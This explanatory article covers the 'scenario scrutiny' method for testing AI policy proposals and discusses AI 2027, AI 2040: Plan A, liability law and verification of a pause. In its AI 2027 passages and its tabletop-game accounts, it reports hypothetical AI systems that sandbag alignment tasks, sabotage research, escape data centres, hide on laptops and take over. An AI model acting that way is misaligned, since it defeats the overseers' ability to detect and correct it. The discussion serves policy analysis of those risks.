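# Scenario scrutiny: testing AI policy proposals by writing out how they would play out

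## What scenario scrutiny is and how it grew out of AI 2027

Scenario scrutiny is a way of testing AI policy proposals. The proposer tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy takes effect and makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops being believable. The method comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo introduced it on 28 October 2025 in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post on the group's blog.

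Turner and Kokotajlo think that many plans for handling very capable AI "fall apart under scenario scrutiny", and that proposers who find the weak points this way can improve their plans. They list six kinds of weakness, including empty appeals to nice values and failure to address the hard part of the problem. The scenario's writer repeatedly asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better by changing only its own action.

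These plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do about everything a human can do with their mind. In an August 2026 interview with the legal publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo called AGI a "deliberately vague term" and declined to argue over whether existing systems already qualify. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly if AI systems do the AI research themselves, since each improvement would speed up further research. People in the field call this very fast progress an intelligence explosion, or takeoff. Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend, and an AI with other goals is misaligned. Most of these plans are motivated by the fear that nobody could stop a misaligned superintelligence.

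### How the group wrote AI 2027

In August 2021 Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a guess at how AI would develop over the next five years. He got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason by writing out intermediate steps. He promised a sequel in the post. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, and the job limited what he could say in public. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

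*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, is a descriptive scenario, a detailed story of what its authors think could well happen. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all of its coding early in 2027, and China steals its model. Over about a year, an intelligence explosion takes OpenBrain from automated coding to superintelligence. During that time, people inside the company notice signs of misalignment, including what looks like sabotage of alignment research. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

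The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, misaligned AIs effectively control everything by 2030 and kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and the AIs turn out to be aligned, although the company doesn't have enough time to be sure of this.

The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. By their account, they wrote the race ending first and added the other branch because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games where each participant acts on the goals of a government,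 company or AI.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland described some of the difficulties of writing the scenario. If a writer picks the single most likely event for each month, the resulting world is too uneventful. In his example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the odds of at least one such event over three years are about two in three (1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 0.67). The team also had to commit to details that they thought improbable. For instance, they gave the AIs one specific set of goals, to which Lifland recalled assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They tried to get the broad course of events right and filled in the rest so that readers would have something definite to dispute.

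Kokotajlo and his co-authors stated that AI 2027 "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. This also applies to the slowdown ending, which is the better of two outcomes they could imagine from that starting point, but not one they were advising anyone to aim for.

### The year in the title

Kokotajlo and colleagues were not sure of 2027, though many readers took the title to mean that they were. In the introduction they called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo gave his own median for AGI as 2028 and, from memory, Lifland's as 2030 or 2032.

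A mode and a median can sit that far apart because forecasts of this kind have a long tail on the late side. Lifland's numbers for a fully automated coder, as he gave them to AXRP, show the shape: a 20% chance by about the end of 2027, even odds by 2032, and 75% only by the late 2030s or 2040. (He gave these before the group's revision of April 2026.)

The mismatch also arose because Kokotajlo's median moved later while the team was writing. It was close to 2027 when they began, and they kept the original dates because moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

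Lifland concedes that the name helped fix attention on the date. The confusion also shaped later coverage. When Kokotajlo lengthened his estimates after publication, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back" his timeline. His median had moved from 2028 to around 2030, but a reader who knew only the title *AI 2027* would have assumed that he was retreating from 2027.

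The estimates have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again, judging that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027.

### From forecast to recommendation

The group was in effect doing scenario scrutiny before it had a name for it. Lifland told AXRP that while working on AI 2027, the team spent some time trying to write a slowdown ending that would still turn out well if two or three months of delay were not enough to solve alignment. They could not write one that seemed realistic. A longer delay required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make. So they published an ending in which humanity is luckier than it should expect to be. Lifland thought the failed attempts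 were useful because they taught the team that the difficulty was the race with China, which left too little time for the technical work.

The team could do little more about this within a forecast, which has to predict what governments will do rather than what they should do. The next project was therefore a prescriptive scenario, a detailed story in which governments adopt the authors' recommended policies and the authors predict what follows. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Lifland that the slowdown ending forecast government decisions but was somewhat wishful about alignment, while the new scenario would be wishful about governments but forecast the technical side. Lifland agreed, and added that people barely got by in the slowdown ending, whereas the team now wanted to show what would give "a very high chance of making things go well". The AI Futures Project released the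 result, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026.

Turner and Kokotajlo announced a "policy playbook" of arguments in October 2025, and they gave stress-testing as one reason for pairing it with a scenario. Lifland explained more concretely that writing a scenario forces the team to work out all the rules an international agreement would need and what each party would be trying to do under them. People had already proposed treaties and moratoriums, and some had drafted them, but he wanted to see one play out.

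Another motive was to reach a wide audience. AI 2027 found a far larger one than its authors expected, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it included Vice President JD Vance. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group was building on that success and that the new scenario was "a vehicle for conveying" its recommendations. This aim partly conflicts with testing those recommendations, because an author who wants to persuade has some reason to gloss over the weak points that a test is meant to find.

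### What passing the test is worth

Turner and Kokotajlo consider passing scenario scrutiny necessary for a good policy, but not sufficient. They call it "a big red flag" if a proposer cannot write a plausible scenario in which the policy solves the hard problems.

They compare it to bidding for a construction contract. A firm submits a blueprint, a breakdown of costs and calculations showing that the building will stand. Submitting these documents doesn't entitle the firm to the contract, but it is reasonable to demand them from every bidder because they make unrealistic plans much easier to spot. The comparison holds only up to a point, because an engineer can check structural calculations against known physics, while competent readers may disagree about whether a story about AI is "plausible". A proposer may also fail to write the story for lack of skill or knowledge, even if the policy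 is largely sound, which is presumably why they call such a failure a red flag and not a refutation.

Turner and Kokotajlo accept that the result of scenario scrutiny depends on what future the reader expects. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI may reach a different answer from someone who worries about misaligned AI and an arms race, because they will test policies in different scenarios. Turner and Kokotajlo think this is useful because the two people can then argue about which scenario is more likely instead of misunderstanding each other. For the same reason, Kokotajlo thinks people should normally publish their proposals and scenarios. Turner and Kokotajlo write that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

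Their other comparison is with war planning. One general might propose that army group A land at a certain beach and take a certain city by a given date, that group B come in through the harbour and push south, and that A meanwhile dig in against the counterattack expected from the west. Another might propose to land everyone and drive for the capital. Officers choosing between plans would want all of them to be as detailed as the first, so that they could see whether the planner had thought about what the enemy would do. An AI policy plan should also allow for the reactions of opponents and third parties, which here are the AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Military planners, however, have past wars to learn from. AI 2027 compares its own task to predicting a third world war, but describes it as an even larger departure from past cases.

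Scenario scrutiny suits what Turner and Kokotajlo call "grand plans", proposals meant to get the world through the entire arrival of AGI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he was thinking more of ambitious visions for handling AI than of specific bill text. He thinks people who have no plan and expect to muddle through should also write out what that would look like, and he offers AI 2027 as a suggestion of how it might go.

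Smaller measures need a less demanding test. Their advocate can write out the future they expect by default, add the measure and see what changes. If the ending stays the same, that is not a failure for a policy that was only meant to help a little. The advocate should then look for a scenario in which the measure does matter, and ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the default one to reach it.

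Turner and Kokotajlo credit Neil Chilson with earlier work on using scenarios to red-team AI bills, which means deliberately attacking a draft to find its faults. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and formerly worked at the Federal Trade Commission, according to *About Neil* (2025), a biography submitted for a congressional hearing. Unlike a grand plan, a bill has a fixed text and a limited aim.

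### The difference from scenario planning

Scenario planning is an older practice with a similar name, in which planners write several different futures and prepare for all of them. Katzke (2024) recommended it for AI governance in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions in this field.

The British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible futures, on 15 June 2026. For the first edition, in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses the same method but adds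 a sixth uncertainty, the displacement of workers. Its futures range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office assigns them no probabilities and says they are not predictions.

All five futures deliberately leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test any policy they are considering against each one. In scenario scrutiny, the author writes the policy into the story. The five futures are the better tool for a British department that wants to know whether a retraining scheme would hold up under both fast and slow progress. But someone proposing a treaty between the United States and China has to work out how both governments would behave after signing it, which requires a story that includes the treaty.

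## How the test works and the six weaknesses it looks for

In their AI Futures Project post, Turner and Kokotajlo explain scenario scrutiny mostly through examples and don't give a recipe. The method comes to roughly this:

1. State the policy as something that particular people do by a particular date. "Slow AI down" is too vague to test. "From 2028, the US and China stop training more capable models and admit each other's inspectors to their data centres" is specific enough.
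2. Fix a starting situation: how capable the best AIs are, who has them, how far behind the rivals are, and what the governments know.
3. Let the policy take effect and ask "what happens next?" for each month or year.
4. At every turn, ask "is the world in equilibrium?" If some government or company has a better move available, either write that move into the story or give a reason why the actor doesn't make it.
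5. Go back and change the assumptions with "what if?" questions. What if alignment is much harder than expected? What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator? What if AGI takes longer, and China has time to build its own supply chain for chips?

The writer may make one large assumption, that governments adopt the policy. Everything after that has to be a prediction, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. For example, the writer can assume that two presidents sign a treaty but has to predict whether it holds.

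The "what if?" questions only help if the writer takes the answers seriously. On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, Kokotajlo gave the example of a war game the Japanese navy ran before the Battle of Midway. As he tells it, the officer playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north, and it wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. Kokotajlo considers war-gaming a higher level of scrutiny than writing a scenario, because someone has the job of making the plan fail.

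### Plans with a missing step

An applause light is a phrase that wins approval without telling anyone what to do. Turner and Kokotajlo's example is a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI. To write even the first month of that scenario, the proposer has to know which countries belong, how they vote, who controls the finished AI, and what happens when an outvoted member wants to leave. A proposer whose idea goes no further than "democracy good" won't have these answers and will get stuck at the start.

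Turner and Kokotajlo add that some proposals for multinational development have real content. For the others, writing out the scenario shows that there isn't yet a policy to judge, whatever the reader expects from AI. The proposer can then fill in the details.

"Beat China to AGI" is more specific, but it leaves out what the US would do after winning. Turner and Kokotajlo call this weakness uninterrogated consequences and take their example from the essayist Gwern. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern jokingly lays out the plan in four steps: win the race, set off a rush by other countries that now know AGI is possible, "???", and profit. If the US got AGI a year before China, it could spend the year hacking Chinese AI programmes, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the mainland, license the technology to China, or just enjoy fast economic growth until the Chinese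 AGIs arrive.

Gwern also rejects the answer that the AGIs will think of something. If the government is unwilling to carry out any workable plan, hearing one from an AGI doesn't help. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked "then what?" once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects.

An advocate of racing could reply that, in an intelligence explosion, a year is long enough to leave China behind for good. That may be right, but the plan would still be incomplete, because someone would have to decide how to use the lead and what to do about a frightened China in the meantime.

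### An analogy that depends on the forecast

The case against re-skilling is less clear-cut, but Turner and Kokotajlo conclude that re-skilling is a bad proposal because AGI, unlike earlier machines, can also do the work that people would retrain for. Some people favour retraining programmes because past automation made societies richer and created new jobs for the workers it displaced. Turner and Kokotajlo ask them to write out a world in which human-level AI has automated all knowledge work. Office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The scenario's writers would then have to work out whether there are enough of those jobs, how long the automated researchers need to solve robotics and take the manual jobs as well, and what the companies that rent out AI labour will want to do.

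This does show that past transitions are weak evidence about AGI, but whether retraining would fail depends on how quickly robotics advances. One reader with a hardware background commented on the AI Futures Project blog that robotics will keep moving "one physical prototype at a time", however fast language models improve. If so, an office worker who retrained as an electrician might have many good years of work. A scenario helps him and the authors see that they disagree about the speed of robotics, but it can't settle the disagreement.

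### Reasons to cheat

Many proposals also depend on optimistic assumptions. Turner and Kokotajlo are particularly concerned about stories in which someone ignores their incentives for no apparent reason. Their example is an international agreement on AI safety. Its signatories would otherwise be racing to AGI, so they are probably looking for ways to break out of it.

The equilibrium question, whether any actor could do better by changing only its own action, is a check for this. In symbols, the world is in equilibrium when

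uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every actor i and every alternative a′ᵢ open to it. Here aᵢ is what the actor does in the story, a₋ᵢ is what all the others do, and uᵢ is how much the actor values the result. A single government with a single better move is enough to break the condition.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, take two states that have agreed to pause AI development. Keeping the pause is worth 10 to a state. Racing in secret is worth 15 if nobody detects it and 0 if the other side does. If the chance of detection is p, secret racing is worth 15(1 − p) on average. The state therefore complies only if

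10 ≥ 15(1 − p), which means p ≥ 1/3.

If the chance of detection is 20%, cheating is worth 12, so a writer whose scenario has both states comply needs to explain why. If the chance is 50%, cheating is worth 7.5, and the state does better by complying.

More generally, if keeping the pause is worth K, undetected racing R and detected racing C, then p has to be at least (R − K)/(R − C). The answer is quite sensitive to the payoffs:

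| Illustrative case | Keeps the pause | Races undetected | Races and is caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 15 | 0 | 33% |
| Winning brings lasting dominance | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Harsher punishment | 10 | 15 | −15 | 17% |
| State suspects its rival of cheating | 5 | 15 | 0 | 67% |
| Secret project too small to achieve much | 10 | 9 | 0 | None |

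Lasting dominance is the worrying case for AI. A government that expects superintelligence to give it control over its rivals will value getting there first so highly that modest inspections won't deter it.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Similarly, Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Inspectors could find nearly all the chips and still miss a secret project running on the rest, so neither figure is the p in the formula. But that project would be small, and on Kokotajlo's account it couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Finding most of the chips therefore helps mainly by making cheating less valuable, as in the last row of the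 table. In *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the AI Futures Project acknowledge that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The same question applies to officials inside one country. Neil Chilson wrote *Red Teaming AI Legislation* in 2024, when California's AI safety bill SB 1047 was nearing its final votes. He complained that the bill's supporters assumed its enforcers would be careful and reasonable, and he wrote two scenarios in which they weren't.

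In Chilson's first story, set in 2030, a security company checks its software updates with a tool that relies partly on a large AI model. The tool misses a bad update, which stops millions of Californian computers from starting and causes $400 million in damage. The bill's threshold for this kind of harm was $500 million, but it also covered harms of "comparable severity". A prosecutor who wants a big case goes after the AI developer, which is richer and more famous than the toolmaker. In the second story, an official who wants to halt AI development starts investigating developers' safety plans as soon as they submit them, without waiting for an accident. Chilson had opposed the bill from the start and deliberately imagined aggressive officials. His stories show what the bill's wording might allow, but they give little idea of how often it would happen.

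### Leaders who ignore their incentives

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that the equilibrium question "really goes out the window with people like Trump", citing tariffs and incoherent export controls, which seemed driven by ego or whim. The reader was sure that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy would shift massively, even though American incentives would stay basically the same.

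Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium and uses the question as a "sanity check". If a plan works only when a major actor behaves significantly against its incentives, that counts against the plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out. A proposer can say that the plan needs the president to act irrationally in a particular way, and then argue that he probably will. Turner and Kokotajlo had said something similar in a footnote, where they allowed that actors may be ignorant, fail to coordinate or overlook an option, but said the writer should state this explicitly.

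The equilibrium question works well for finding plans that need somebody to be irrational, but it is less useful for finding plans that need everybody to be rational. In the pause example, a 50% chance of detection is high enough on paper to deter cheating, but a leader who believes the chance is 20% will cheat anyway, and one who feels humiliated might too. A treaty can therefore break even when it is in equilibrium, so the writer has to look for this weakness with a "what if?" question.

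Another commenter thought that the method leaves out authority. Every scenario relies on unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule whom and who complies without enforcement. The commenter argued that many scenarios fail because nobody in them has the legitimate power to do what the plot requires. This seems right, and it is a separate problem from incentives, since a minister may have good reason to order a pause but no legal power to do so. Writers can cover authority within the existing procedure by naming who makes each decision and what power they use.

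### The pause that came before its technology

Turner and Kokotajlo found an inconsistency in their plan while drafting what became *AI 2040*. They wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. Then they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the scenario, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American push for Covid-19 vaccines. They say this changed which policies they thought were priorities today.

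This case is the best evidence in their post that the method works, because it is the only one where they report that the method changed a real plan. They describe their policy examples as necessarily oversimplified. But the importance of verification was already known, and an arms-control specialist could have told the team about it without a story. Almost four months before the post, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can hinge on whether countries can verify them.

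The team worked out the order of events by writing the story. If the pause has to begin before superhuman coders exist, the technology has to be ready by then, and somebody has to start developing it earlier. The original plan has this flaw on any timeline, though it is more urgent on a short one. Policy researchers can reach similar recommendations by ordinary analysis. For example, the think tank IFP proposes an industry consortium to build prototypes, prize competitions, a fully verifiable data centre and a federal research programme on verification.

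### Where liability drops out of the story

The last weakness is missing what's important. The example is liability law, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Under strict liability, they would pay even if they had been careful. Turner and Kokotajlo imagine that Congress passes such a law in 2026 and that events then unfold as in the AI 2027 scenario.

By September 2027 in that story, OpenBrain is using an AI called Agent-4 internally. Agent-4 speeds up the company's research 50-fold, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to a year of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain isn't sure that Agent-4 is aligned. Its researchers find, for instance, that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, almost as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to do them badly. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have the older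 Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. But all the evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind.

If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it risks losing control to a misaligned AI, but shutting Agent-4 down would cripple its research and give DeepCent the lead. The liability law doesn't change this choice, because there may be no court left to award damages after a loss of control, and OpenBrain's leaders fear a Chinese victory more than a lawsuit. The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but OpenBrain has never released Agent-4.

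Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants liability to be the centre of AI governance, concedes much of this in *The limits of liability* (2024). He accepts that liability can't deal with some race dynamics. For example, a court could hardly hold a lab liable for publishing work that helped laggards catch up and so pushed the leaders to be less careful. He also thinks liability has limited influence over foreign developers with few assets in the country, and over governments that nationalise labs.

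Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) therefore proposes charging developers for the risk of such a catastrophe after a near miss. Weil imagines an AI that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that scales with the dangerous capabilities of their models. He argues that the expectation of liability should shape companies' decisions well before any verdict.

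This version does better than the one Turner and Kokotajlo test, but it also has trouble with Agent-4. The warning signs appear inside OpenBrain's research, where no outsider has been injured, so nobody can sue. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if such smaller accidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. Insurance might work earlier, since a developer without cover couldn't deploy its system. But in AI 2027, OpenBrain promises to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, then counts only external release as deployment, so the institute never sees the AIs OpenBrain uses internally. An insurance law with the same gap would miss Agent-4. Weil could fix this by extending the requirement to internal use, the sort of improvement that scenario scrutiny is good for.

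The example is also somewhat unfair to him. In a footnote to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to intervene. A policy that works through courts will look useless under those assumptions. The example is a strong argument against people who share these expectations and still offer liability as their plan, and Turner and Kokotajlo say they have many such people in mind. If someone expects a slower race or more powerful courts, the example mostly identifies what the two sides should argue about.

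### How far the story has to bend

Defenders of liability may say they are worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts survive to punish the developer, or that liability was only ever one part of a package. Turner and Kokotajlo accept both replies. Their test for smaller measures then applies, which is to see how much the advocate has to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" before liability matters.

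The scenario would have to change a lot for liability to alter the decision about Agent-4. DeepCent would have to be much further behind or subject to similar rules. An earlier accident would need to have injured people outside the company, and the White House would have to let the courts interfere with a race it is determined to win.

It needs much less in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini. In the week before the release, outside evaluators train the model further on public data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway because the model resists misuse as long as it stays on the company's own servers. A company that expected to pay for the damage from an attack, or had to persuade an insurer to cover it, might well have waited until it was surer that nobody could steal the model. Liability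 would have reduced the danger from terrorists, but delaying this release would probably not have stopped OpenBrain from building Agent-4 for its own use, so AI 2027 would have ended in much the same way.

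## AI 2040: Plan A, the authors' test of their own proposal

The AI Futures Project says few people put AI policies through scenario scrutiny because testing your own favourite policy may turn up awkward problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. So the group started with its own proposal. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* and 17 supplements on subjects from chip verification to the governance of space. They asked critics to compare it with the best existing plans rather than with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices.

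### The deal

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the US and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project has it arriving in 2030. With the deal, it arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo explained the terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July 2026:

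1. Nobody automates AI research at full speed, so progress stays near its pace of the last couple of decades.
2. Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train AIs, including the designs and the alignment techniques. They don't publish the finished models, and the data centres that serve customers stay private.
3. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which should mostly happen by itself if research is slow and public.
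4. If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the computing power (usually called compute) that they have built since it began.

To make the last rule workable, the US builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in one such as Canada. Each could then seize or wreck its rival's data centres without firing missiles at the rival's home territory. The new chips also stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

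Each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others can see what it allows. In the mid-2030s, they all pause AI development at the level of top human experts in basically every profession until alignment research has caught up. Society still changes enormously. The economy grows by about 85% in a single year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A citizens' dividend supports people who have lost their jobs.

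### Telling a prediction from a recommendation

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should take everything in the story as a prediction except the main recommendations, which are in a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions".

He admits that this is harder than it sounds. The team noticed the problem before launch and could have delayed to do more about it. His example of a grey area is the dividend, which in the story the US pays first to its own citizens and later to everyone in the world, with foreigners getting less. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but the lower rate for foreigners is only their guess at what a real government would do. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

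Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has the same complaint about a much bigger matter, the handover of control to AIs. (He consulted part-time for the AI Futures Project, which paid him to write his critique but didn't review it.) In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and humanity hands over control in 2040. Ngo couldn't tell whether the authors want a handover that fast or think nothing slower is feasible. He would want it to take far longer, and he had advised them to remove every date after the deal.

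This makes the test harder to assess. If the authors are predicting the fast handover, it is a side effect of Plan A and counts against the plan, but if they are recommending it, they could just change it.

The scenario assumes fairly convenient timing as well as willing governments. When the deal begins in 2029, the full automation of AI research is still about a year away. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone is the end of 2028, and he thinks real events will probably move faster than the story. His colleagues' forecasts vary a lot, and 2029 isn't an absurd choice, but if the milestone arrives at his median date, the negotiators will have started too late.

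### The other branches

When the new president has to choose, the scenario presents a flowchart with four alternatives. The letters A to D began as the team's private shorthand, according to the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", lets the companies race. Under Plan C, the US regulates them, but only as far as it can without losing its lead over China, which means a delay of a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to make the lead last longer. Plan S shuts down development of new AIs, though in the scenario's version people can keep using existing ones.

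The authors wrote a short scenario for each. In the stories for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the US won't let China verify American compliance. The authors chose to have the US refuse, and that choice matters a lot because the stories might well have turned into something like Plan A if the US had accepted inspectors.

Kokotajlo objects to Plan S mainly because he thinks the agreement would eventually break down and progress would resume at full speed. He also worries that a secret project would overtake a world that had stopped completely, and he doesn't want to give up the benefits of human-level AI. He might switch to Plan S if he were convinced that countries could keep a deal going for decades.

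AI 2040: Plan A includes branches in which its own proposal fails. The authors think the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe is safe, probably early on, while they are still learning. Their next biggest worry is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

In another branch, the Chinese Communist Party hides a project under a hydroelectric plant. The team worked out how much electricity the project would need, how the smuggled chips would get there and how fast the research would go. The day after the launch, Thomas Larsen (2026) posted *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work. In it, he estimates that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute goes 6 times slower (80% confidence interval: 3.5 to 8). If the same ratio holds for the next tenfold cut, a secret project with a hundredth of a leading project's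 compute would be 36 times slower.

Kokotajlo adds that anyone who still thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant data centres to get there within months if nobody restrains them. Such a person, he argues, has even more reason to fear the present race. This is a good reply to someone who prefers racing, but it doesn't make the secret project any less dangerous to Plan A.

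### About a hundred games

The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises. Most began a few months before AI research is automated in the AI 2027 scenario, or in a version of it that takes place up to three years later. Games lasted six or seven turns and covered about a year of simulated time.

These games usually ended with superintelligent AIs that could easily have taken over if they were misaligned, because the humans had kept putting AIs in charge of things in order to beat each other. The person playing the AIs decided whether they were aligned, which determined whether they took over. In one game, AIs at several companies told their CEOs that they couldn't safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but the CEOs told them to go faster.

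Often the US and China agreed to shut everything down after a frightening incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, but by then it was usually too late. Three or four games ended in almost the same position. An international coalition controlled most of the world's compute and was rebuilding AI slowly, one or both superpowers had a small secret project, and a rogue AI was hiding on other people's laptops. The players ran out of time before finding out who would win.

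About ten games started from Plan A. Players were told to assume that the US and China had informally agreed to something like it, and had to negotiate the details. Kokotajlo says these games went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two of them, the countries limited compute without making research public. They couldn't see what companies were using the compute for, so they kept cutting it, and alignment research made little progress because few people had AIs to work with. Then a new administration took office and let the companies race, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

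The better average is weak evidence for Plan A. The authors ran the games, and the Plan A games assumed an agreement between the two governments, which Kokotajlo considers unlikely. The games also can't show that alignment would succeed, because a player decided whether it did. The failures are more informative because the players found them even with the deal in place. The new administration is an especially believable problem, since a deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 has to survive at least two more presidential elections.

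The authors put the probability that the world adopts Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo thinks that even if this happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

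### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that it holds back software while compute keeps growing, so if the deal collapses, everyone can race with far more compute than they had before. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raised the objection when he read a draft and later published it in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire.

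In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion 5 times faster, so an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would be 5² = 25 times faster, and one after a collapse in 2040 would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster. The table applies his figure and Larsen's range to an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute.

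| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | Deal collapses in 2033 | Deal collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (bottom of Larsen's range) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (Larsen's best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 (top of Larsen's range) | 6 days | 2 hours |

Larsen's estimate is for a single factor of ten. Applying it four times in a row is a big extrapolation, and something other than compute might well become the bottleneck. On the other hand, the table leaves out the algorithms that companies would have published but regulators would have banned, which a cheat could start using at once. If compute matters a lot, secret projects with few chips threaten Plan A less, but a government that has a full set of data centres and breaks the deal threatens it more.

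The authors knew about this problem, and their answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts it would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and the explosion could be over by then. The cheating side could also have troops ready to defend its data centres. But he worries most that the other side would choose not to destroy anything.

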